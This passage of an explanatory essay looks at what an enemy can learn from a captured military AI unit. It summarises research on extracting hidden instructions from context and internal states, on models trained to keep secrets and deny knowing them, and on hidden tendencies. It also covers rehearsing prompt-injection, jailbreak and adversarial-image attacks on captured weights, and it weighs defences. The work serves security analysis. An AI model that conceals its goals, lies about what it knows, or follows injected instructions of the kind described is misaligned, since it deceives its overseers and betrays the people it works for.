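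A force that relies only on its units erasing themselves makes a similar mistake, with less excuse, because drones often come down intact and erasure will sooner or later fail on one of them. The mistake is serious only if the unit holds information the enemy could use. A munition whose stored route expires on impact can reasonably do without further protection, but an instance that holds its group's plans for the next week needs orders written on the assumption that the enemy may read them.

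### Reading the context without asking

A captor who gets scout 417 running and unlocked may not need to question it. The software keeps the scout's context in memory as text, which the captor could read as they would a captured soldier's diary.

Deleting the text would not be enough. While a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, called *internal states* or hidden states, and software often keeps related numbers in memory to save time. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs almost always produce different internal states, so someone who has the states can recover the text. In simplified form,

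*hₜ = F(w, s₁, …, sₜ)*

where *w* is the weights, *s₁* to *sₜ* are the first *t* tokens and *hₜ* is the state at position *t*. The first state depends only on the first token. The attacker tries possible tokens until the computed state matches, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token order this way takes at most 500,000 trials. Guessing the whole order at once could take about 10⁴⁷. The method requires the weights and the states for every position at one layer of the model.

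In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The search recovered ten-token passages exactly in 66.9% of cases, and in 97.5% when it considered more candidates for each token. Ten tokens make seven or eight words, so the result does not show how well the search would work on several pages of orders.

Someone who sees only the model's output has a harder task. Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered hidden instructions from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. In their best case, they raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. If the model runs in a distant data centre, its designers can block this attack by sending the field unit only the finished text.

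### Drawing a secret out by questions

Questioning matters more when the captor can talk to the instance but cannot read its memory. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, and then measured how often a second, smaller model could work it out. They built three kinds:

- One received a coded instruction in its context, such as to answer in Polish, and had to obey without revealing it.
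- Another had learned the user's sex in training.
- The last gave hints about a secret word that it would not state.

The first kind is most like a scout with orders. The best methods were to write the opening of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They worked more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's sex, but did poorly with the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language helped.

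The test favored the questioner. The second model was looking for a known type of secret and had five guesses at the instruction. The code was Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters, which the original model could already partly decode. But a captor would also have a good idea of what to look for, such as a position, a time or a target.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to the same secret-keeping models. They trained another model to take internal states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. This second model could be useful even while the first was giving harmless replies, much as the microphones at Trent Park picked up what the generals kept from their interrogators. It identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 52% and 4% for the best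 earlier methods that read internal states. Training it for a model with 8 billion weights took ten hours on one data-centre processor, so a captor who already had the weights could easily do the same.

Commercial products also carry hidden instructions in their context. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to try to extract these instructions from 41 models, with up to 20 attempts on each. The agent counted an extraction as successful when different approaches produced similar answers, and by that standard it succeeded with all 41. In 33 cases, it only had to ask the model once to describe its own instructions.

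The perfect score overstates what the agent learned. About two-thirds of the extractions contained only the model's basic identity and general guidelines, and 2% reproduced the actual wording. A captor could learn from a paraphrase that a scout is watching a bridge, but the paraphrase may omit the exact coordinates of a meeting point.

Telling a model not to reveal its instructions gave little protection. Zheng and colleagues tested four models with instructions they had written, and scored how closely the extracted text matched the original. An order not to reveal the instructions lowered the score by 6% on average, though with one model extraction worked slightly better when the order was included. A detailed description of the agent's tactics lowered the score by 18.4%. The equivalent rule for Allied airmen, to give only name, rank and number, also gave little protection against Scharff.

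### Asking again from the same state

A prisoner remembers what his interrogator asked yesterday and can guess what the interrogator wants, so Scharff had to pretend that new information bored him. A captor who has saved a copy of an AI instance's context can restore it after every question, leaving the instance with no memory of the earlier ones. The captor can therefore ask bluntly and start again if that fails.

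If an instance reveals its orders in 2% of its answers, and the answers vary at random, a captor who restarts it 100 times and asks each time has an 87% chance of learning them. The captor can run all 100 attempts at the same time on separate computers, whereas Fort Hunt needed 547 army staff for a few thousand prisoners. If the model never reveals its orders in reply to a particular question, repeating that question won't help, but the captor can try thousands of others just as easily.

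Deceiving an AI instance also takes less staging. Fort Hunt needed actors to play Red Cross workers, but someone who controls 417's software can write a fake message from its headquarters straight into its context, or feed it pictures of its own base. The instance has no other inputs that could show it is in a laboratory.

### Sorting true answers from invented ones

The captor still has to recognise the one true answer among 100. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, either because of their training or because they lack the information and produce something plausible.

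Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers asked 90 questions ten times each and checked the answers against more than 1,500 known facts. They counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. With one model, ordinary questioning recovered 26% of the facts. Retraining that model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised the figure to 73%, so it must already have held the additional facts. No method removed the false answers completely.

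The models were also fairly good at spotting their own falsehoods when the researchers presented an answer as another model's work. A captor could use this to filter answers, but without an answer key he couldn't measure how well the filter worked.

Agreement between an AI's answers is weak evidence that they are true. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those did so every time. A thousand copies restored from one scout share the same context and errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two prisoners from different units, who have seen different things. The captor can get better evidence by checking an answer independently, for example by sending a drone to the supposed meeting point.

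A force could use the capture of its own AI instances to deceive the enemy. In 1943 the British put false invasion plans on a dead body and let it wash ashore in Spain, where German intelligence read them. A force could likewise leave false messages in the contexts of AI scouts it expects to lose, if it can keep the scouts from acting on them.

### Goals that no message mentions

A captor may also want to know how the instance would behave in situations its orders don't cover. Training can give a model tendencies that aren't written in any text a captor could read. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden tendency.

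The investigator found the tendency in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue. Against the models whose training made them most resistant, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool pushed the models' internal states towards honesty and lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. It led models to admit to faults they did not have, just as pressure from human interrogators produces false confessions, and this sent the investigator after false leads.

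A captor who holds the weights can experiment on the model instead of talking to it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns to show it openly with less change. They measured

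*R = score after partial training ÷ score after full training*

For an openly available Qwen model, changing 5% of the numbers gave an *R* of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which earlier researchers had caught the model doing after a long search. *R* was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which that search had not found. In another test, the partial training could distinguish five models with hidden behaviours from models without them, but ten questioning methods could not.

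The captor can test only for behaviours he has already thought of, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic investigation. Anything he learned with the method would be a property of the weights, and so of every identical copy.

### From the laboratory to a captured scout

None of this applies to most drones now in service, because a vision program that compares pictures has no written orders to disclose. The experiments used language models, most with 8 to 70 billion weights, and researchers had planted most of the secrets. The smaller models could run on a good computer in a vehicle today, but researchers have not questioned an instance taken from a military unit in any public experiment.

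Even an instance that answers freely can reveal only what its training and context contain. Von Thoma could describe rockets because he had once visited a test site and remembered it for years. Scout 417 has no experience outside its mission, and its order about the bridge is useless after dawn. A command vehicle would be much more useful to capture, because its group's plans may remain valid for days.

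The force that loses a scout can also assess the damage more easily than an army that loses a general. It can keep a copy of every order and message it sent to 417, so it can list what the enemy may now know, except for anything the scout saw or heard after its last report. The Germans could only guess what von Thoma remembered, and did not know he was talking.

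## Does one captured copy expose every identical copy?

After scout 417 is captured, its commanders can cancel the order about the bridge, move the meeting point and tell the fleet to stop accepting the old key. They can't as quickly change how the other 999 scouts respond to what they see, because all of them run the weights the enemy now holds. The captured scout can therefore show the enemy how the others would react to a particular trick. A human prisoner can tell his captors what he knows, but he can't show them how every soldier in his regiment would react.

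The weights determine a scout's habits, such as how close it flies before it identifies a vehicle's type, or which way it turns when someone shoots at it. They also determine which inputs cause every copy to make the same mistake. Each scout has its own context.

### A thousand tries in private

Suppose that one in every 1,000 sentences the enemy might paint on a road makes the scouts' model abandon its task. Without a captured copy, the enemy has to test sentences on scouts in flight. If it tries 1,000 different ones, the chance that at least one works is

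*1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

On average it gets one success and 999 failures. Any failure may turn up in a scout's photographs and alert the scouts' commanders.

With a copy on its own computers, the enemy can run the same 1,000 trials without anyone noticing. At five seconds each, they take 83 minutes. Running 5,000 takes about seven hours and raises the chance of finding a working sentence above 99%. The enemy then paints only that sentence. If it works on every copy every time, the enemy succeeds in all of the next 1,000 encounters instead of one.

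Researchers who attack software agents already test their attacks offline before running them on the live system. *GitInject* (2026) covers AI agents that help maintain software projects. Each live trial took 60 to 120 seconds. The researchers rebuilt the agent's input on their own machine, where a trial took under five seconds, then confirmed the result with a single live run.

The calculation assumes that success depends on the sentence and not on luck. If every sentence worked at random once in 1,000 tries, the enemy would learn nothing from rehearsing. A public competition shows that real models fall between these extremes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 AI models would read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to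 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran a sample of the successful attacks on the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to fool, these attacks worked again at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an attack that had worked once was therefore about a hundred times as likely to succeed as an average attempt.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of rehearsal, because the average includes many clumsy attempts. The participants also saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while an enemy would have to guess much of what another scout's context contains.

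### Running a copy and reading its weights

An enemy can rehearse attacks on a captured copy without reading its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who hold the whole model, those who see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers. On a battlefield, the enemy's access depends on where the model runs and how well its designers secured it.

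| What the enemy has | What it can do | Will the fleet's operators notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A unit with readable weights | Run any number of copies and calculate how each change to the input alters the output | No |
| A working unit with its weights locked inside | Show it inputs and watch its responses, one unit at a time | No, if the unit is shielded from radio |
| A unit that depends on a model in the rear | Send inputs until someone cuts the unit off | Probably |

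*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows how much rehearsal against a copy can achieve without access to the weights. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They could run its network on any board position but not look inside it. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was weak enough in general to lose to human amateurs.

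The attacking program won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. An enemy could similarly find a weakness in a laboratory and then teach ordinary soldiers to exploit it.

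The attackers of KataGo needed a copy that stayed the same while they practised. A captured scout gives the enemy exactly that.

### What the weights add

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which change to a text would push the model towards a chosen output. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) popularized this approach with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that automatically produced strings of odd characters that made models answer requests they had been trained to refuse. GCG replaces one token at a time with whichever substitute helps most.

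Later work suggests that for language models this calculation is often less useful than trying many sentences. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with a method that does not need access to the weights. One language model writes an injected instruction, another scores how close it came to working, and the first revises it. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this method succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability when computing time is limited.

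The calculation takes more computing power for larger models. In *Heads of Security* (2026), researchers raised their computing budget fiftyfold to attack a model with 70 billion weights, and could still run only 20 test cases. Their attack worked in 12 cases without a defence, 6 with one defence and 7 with another.

One of those defences was Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it by searching over text alone. The two studies used different samples and possibly different versions, so the rates are not directly comparable, but an attacker who had the weights of a model trained this way did worse than one who only kept rewriting sentences.

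The advantage of having the weights may grow as attack methods improve. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents invent and test new white-box methods. The best one succeeded every time on a model and task the agents had not used to develop it, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

*SecPO* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an 8-billion-weight model that was trained to resist injection and then attacked with access to its weights. GCG succeeded in 5.8% of cases and another method in 10.6%. These rates are low, but GCG was the weaker method in the comparison by Hofer and colleagues, and a captor needs only a few successful attacks.

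### Twelve broken defences, and a newer generation

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. The team instead adjusted its attacks to each defence, using large amounts of computing, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that marked or repeated the user's real request, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

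Developers have since made their models much harder to fool. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The low rate left open whether the flaws were gone or the attackers had become too weak to find them.

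The researchers built a stronger attacker. Several teams of AI agents each worked on an injected text, tested it on the target, posted notes on a shared whiteboard and looked at one another's best results. An attack succeeded if it got the target to make a specific software call unrelated to the user's request. The call was usually harmless, so that a model could not pass the test just by recognising a dangerous action.

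The attacker still found texts that worked, even against models that had seemed robust in earlier public tests. Every target resisted considerably less when a more capable model drove the attacking agents. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, resisted poorly. The Gemini models ran without the extra protections Google places around them, so their results apply to the models themselves, not the finished products.

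These agents needed no access to the weights, but they had to test the target repeatedly. A company that sells access to its model can watch for such testing, but a force that loses a scout with the model on board has no way to see what tests are run on it.

### Attacks on a model the enemy did not capture

An attack found on one copy works unchanged on an identical copy. Units that run a different version or model are harder to attack this way, and the evidence on whether attacks *transfer* to them is mixed. The strings from the 2023 study also affected GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, whose internals the researchers could not access, though later work disputed how well they worked. Attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5.

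In the competition data, attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A force that puts its most robust model in a cheap, easily lost scout may therefore help the enemy find attacks that also work on its weaker models.

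Most field units are vision systems, and how well an attack transfers between them depends on the kind of attack. Altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others. The Russian V2U drone's recognition software reportedly builds on the freely available YOLOv5, so an enemy could start developing a misleading paint pattern on the public version before capturing a drone, then refine it on the exact weights of a captured one.

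Models that take pictures as input and answer in words looked safer at first. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) altered pictures to try to make more than 40 open models of this kind give useful answers to harmful requests. A picture built for one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps of adjustment, but hardly ever on any other. A picture built against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

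Two years later, at least some attacks were more successful. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altered images succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access. Even when each colour value could change by at most 12 steps out of 255, the rate on six of those models was 67.3%. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, but Schaeffer and colleagues had also set a demanding goal, because one image had to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Misleading a scout about a single object should be easier.

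All these images were digital files, so success rates for a pattern on a real truck would be lower.

### Should a good design survive disclosure?

Engineers' standard answer to the loss of a machine comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The cipher machines on the USS Pueblo followed this rule. By this argument, losing the weights would not matter if scouts were designed to the same standard.

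But a model's weights help an enemy more than a cipher's design does. An enemy who knows how a good cipher works still has an astronomically large number of keys to try, while one who knows a model's weights can search for the model's mistakes and often find them within a few hours of computing. Cryptographers have no complete proof that their main ciphers are secure either, but they trust them because decades of public attacks have failed. Many defences for learned models, however, have failed as soon as someone attacked them seriously. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence which a cluster of processors can break in a day does not offer security comparable to a cipher's.

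Capture does even more damage to a defence that relies on secrecy. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to instructions in the data. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers did not know its design and 95% of the time when they did.

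Kerckhoffs's rule can still apply to the parts of the unit that are not learned. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models reveal hidden information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker had no access to the models' weights, but a filter that blocks a particular secret does not become weaker when the enemy knows the model whose output it checks.

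For the same reason, Chepuri and Srivastava's signed missions remain secure even if the enemy captures the weights. But the enemy can still search for images that make every scout misreport a bridge.

### Choosing at random

If a scout always circles a hill to the left, an enemy can learn this from a captured copy and wait on the left. A scout that chooses at random is harder to ambush. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning a robot's odds from predicting its next move. In its example, a robot uses a random number generator to play rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who analyses the robot learns that it plays each option a third of the time, which doesn't help in beating it, but one who can also predict the generator's output wins every game.

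The same holds for a scout with *n* equally good routes. An enemy who knows the odds but not the route drawn guesses right with probability *1/n*. This defence needs no proof that the model is free of flaws, because the enemy can know everything about the model without knowing the draw. It needs random numbers that the enemy cannot reproduce. If every unit computes them from the same stored starting value, capturing one scout reveals the whole sequence. This is a problem for identical command vehicles that must all issue the same orders, because they have to share their random numbers to stay in agreement.

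Randomness protects much less against blind spots. If a painted sentence makes a scout leave its post half the time, the enemy can paint it where several scouts will pass. With five independent scouts, the chance that at least one obeys is *1 − 0.5⁵*, or 97%. The chance that all five obey is 3%, so random variation can still stop the enemy from disabling a whole group at once. Without that variation, copies in similar situations would tend to all obey or all ignore the sentence.

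### Updating the fleet

A force that knows it has lost a copy can retrain the model and send out new weights, which weakens old attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues built an image to attack a model that had made one pass through its training data, and the model's responses to it scored about 87.5% on their measure of harmful answers. After two more passes, the same image produced a score of about 40%, compared with roughly 30% for the model with no attack.

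The enemy can search again, though, and in Go a new search quickly succeeded. After Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo, its developers added examples of the attack to its training data. The original attacking program then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a strong setting of the new KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the contest with three defences:

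- Training on examples of the known attack cut the old opponent's win rate to zero. Further practice brought it back to 92%, for 8% of the computing that the defence had used.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat every earlier attacker. A new one won 81% of its games for less than 5% of the defender's computing, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead.
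- A different type of neural network had the same weakness.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring of stones. So retraining had blocked particular versions of the trick but had not taught the program to counter it in general, which human amateurs learn to do easily.

In every one of these contests, the attackers could practise against the updated program. A real enemy would first have to capture a scout with the new weights and get at them. If *U* is the time between updates, *C* the time the enemy takes to obtain a usable new copy and *S* the time it takes to search, the enemy has a working attack for a share of the time equal to

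*1 − (C + S) / U*

or none if *C* + *S* exceeds *U*. With updates every 30 days, ten days to recover a scout and two days to search, the enemy has a working attack for 60% of the war. Weekly updates would leave it none. But each update needs testing, and a scout that rarely returns to base may fly for weeks on old weights.

The formula also assumes that the enemy starts from scratch after each update, but it may not have to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a picture built to attack eight very similar models usually worked on a ninth as well. An enemy that captured scouts after each of several updates would have such a set of models, and might fool the next version before capturing it.

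The scouts' designers can run the same search, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend that developers do so continually. The designers have the new weights before the enemy does, but they have to find every serious flaw, while the enemy needs to find only one.

### The same weights in a different situation

The enemy's copy of 417 is not an exact stand-in for 418, because the enemy doesn't know what is in 418's context.

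This protects plans better than it protects against tricks, because an attacker can search for an input that works across many contexts. Hofer and colleagues optimised injected texts over a range of tasks, and these did as well as or better than texts tailored to a single task, even on tasks that were not part of the search. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, small variations on one template that told the model it was inside a simulation worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A captor can do the same by giving the copy a hundred plausible missions for invented scouts and keeping the sentence that works on most of them. The captor can take the standing instructions from 417, since every scout has them.

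The simple vision programs in today's drones use almost no context beyond the current frame, so a captured copy and a copy in combat will nearly always pick the same target when shown the same frame.

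## Would dividing up secrets or varying the copies limit the damage?

A force that expects to lose units can limit the damage from each loss by giving every unit only the secrets its task requires, which is called *compartmentalization*. It can also run different models in different units, so that a trick the enemy rehearses on one may fail on the others. Both methods predate AI and have drawbacks.

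### The BIGOT list

In September 1943 COSSAC, the Allied staff planning the invasion of France, introduced the marking BIGOT for papers that gave the target area or the exact dates. According to the Eisenhower Foundation (2025), only a small group of officers could see them. Maryland Military History adds that people with access carried BIGOT identity cards. Hundreds of thousands of men eventually had to learn the secret, but commanders told most of them only in the last days before the invasion, inside sealed camps.

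On 28 April 1944, off the south coast of England, German torpedo boats attacked a convoy taking part in Exercise Tiger, the full rehearsal for the landing on Utah Beach. The convoy had one escort and no meaningful radio, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Exercise Tiger*. About 749 American servicemen died, and ten men with BIGOT clearance were missing. A British government history blog, *D-Day is one of the best known invasions in history* (2019), says the ten men had copies of the detailed plans and that the Allies considered calling off the invasion. Searchers eventually found all ten bodies.

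Accounts differ on what a captured man could have told the Germans. The blog says he would have given away both the place and the date, but History Learning Site says the cleared men did not yet know the date. The place alone would have been valuable, since the Allies were running a huge deception to hide it.

Because the list was short, the staff had to account for only ten men. If every officer in the convoy had known the plan, the staff would have had to trace all of them before it could trust the plan again. But restricting who knew the plan couldn't protect what men learned by taking part in the rehearsal. The planners had picked the beach at Slapton Sands because it closely resembled Utah Beach, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Exercise Tiger Debacle, 28 April 1944*. A prisoner with no clearance could have described the beach, and German officers could have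 looked for a similar one in France.

### Compartments for machines

Context is the easiest thing for an AI force to divide. Scout 417 needs to know which bridge to watch, when to stop and where to send its report. It doesn't need last week's messages, and it doesn't need to know the meeting point until it is time to go there. The software can also delete each item when it expires, along with the internal states computed from it, whereas a human officer can't delete his memories. Giving each unit its own keys divides access to communications in the same way.

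Weights are harder to divide, because every copy carries whatever the designers trained into the model. If every scout carries a general planner trained on the force's doctrine and past operations, each captured scout gives the enemy some of that knowledge. Designers could instead keep the planner in the rear and give the scouts a small specialised model that recognises vehicles, counts them and reports. An enemy who captures the small model can still learn how to fool the scouts, but learns little about how their commander plans.

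Suppose that every unit has a 1% chance of capture each day. If all 1,000 scouts hold the week's plan, the enemy will capture about ten copies on the first day. If only ten command vehicles hold it, and they run the same risk, the chance that the enemy gets the plan is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%*

a day, or about 50% over the week. Dividing up the secret helps a great deal, but the vehicles that hold it still need better protection than the scouts. The enemy can also combine what it takes from separate units. Scouts captured at several bridges along one river suggest where the force means to cross, even if none of them holds the plan.

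### The price of knowing little

A unit can't use information that its commanders withhold. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* discusses a popular book on wartime deception, which claims that the British Eighth Army lost a battle in North Africa partly because its commander could not be told that the intelligence about Rommel's coming attack was absolutely accurate. The review warns that the book contains many errors of detail, so the case is only an illustration.

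Scout 417 could fail in a similar way. Suppose its force wants the bridge watched because a friendly column will cross at dawn. At midnight, enemy engineers start placing explosives under the bridge while jamming blocks the radio. A scout told only to count vehicles would count none and stay where it is. Telling it about the column would let it fly back to warn the column, but if the enemy captured the scout first, the enemy would learn about the column too.

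The commander could instead order 417 to fly back if anyone starts working on the bridge, without explaining why. The enemy would learn less from that order, but the commander has to foresee the danger. The scout could also carry the fuller plan in encrypted form and wait for headquarters to broadcast the key. A 16-byte key is much easier to get through jamming than a long briefing, though this doesn't help a scout that receives nothing. Strict limits on what each unit knows suit units with short, predictable tasks but are riskier for units that have to work alone for days.

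### The same average, a different worst case

Dividing up secrets doesn't protect against a trick that exploits the weights all the scouts share, but using different designs might. Suppose a force has 100 units and each design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a particular trick exploits.

| | 100 identical copies | 100 independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 units | 10 units |
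| Chance of losing all 100 | 10% | Practically zero |
| Chance of losing 5 or fewer | 90% | About 6% |
| Chance of losing at least one | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Varying the copies replaces a small chance of disaster with a near certainty of moderate losses, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. A force that can do its job with half its units is better off with independent designs, because its chance of losing more than 20 units is then less than one in a thousand. A force that needs 95 of its units does better with identical copies. So does a force whose units all hold the same secret, since the enemy needs to break only one of them to get it. Varying the copies therefore makes it more important to divide up secrets.

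Real designs fall between these extremes. If any two of *n* units have flaws with correlation *ρ* (0 for independent designs, 1 for identical copies), the losses vary as much as they would with

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent designs. With a correlation of only 0.2, 100 different designs are worth about five. The value of diversity thus depends on whether separately built systems really fail separately.

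### Programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped variation would limit the damage from software faults, and proposed having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before all of them ran on the same million cases.

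Twenty-three of the programs were each right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

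Supporters of the method criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered only one small program and concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI coding agents from several companies instead of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. They failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

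Voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A program worse than 95% of the others failed 429 times, and a group worse than 95% of the other groups failed 419 times, so voting did almost nothing to correct the shared mistake.

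### Language models share mistakes too

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. A force that picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

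The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models will make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model and an Alibaba model made more similar errors than two Alibaba models of different sizes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write. The pairs that differed most still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

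Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the formula above, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range the paper cites for human forecasters, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and some events surprise every forecaster.

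On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Voting helped the coding agents because most of their programs were nearly flawless, but on the legal questions the weaker models could outvote the best one.

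### Is retraining one model enough?

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, with no enemy choosing the questions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, and measured how closely the prompts that broke one model matched those that broke another. The correlation was 0.984 for two models fine-tuned from the same base model and 0.811 when the base models came from separate training runs on the same data. It was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed.

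As a rough illustration, suppose that a force splits its units between two designs and that their flaws correlate this strongly. With *p* as each design's 10% chance of having the flaw, the chance that both have it is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

Two independent designs would cut the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%. Two separately trained base models would cut it to about 8%, and two fine-tuned versions of one base model would cut it only to 9.9%.

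Chang and colleagues varied only the order of the examples when they fine-tuned copies of one base model, so models fine-tuned for different jobs might differ more. Their largest models had a billion weights, and a sentence painted on a road is a different kind of attack from a jailbreak. Further training may also protect better against finely calculated attacks than against well-chosen words, since the altered picture that Schaeffer and colleagues built lost much of its effect after their model was trained further.

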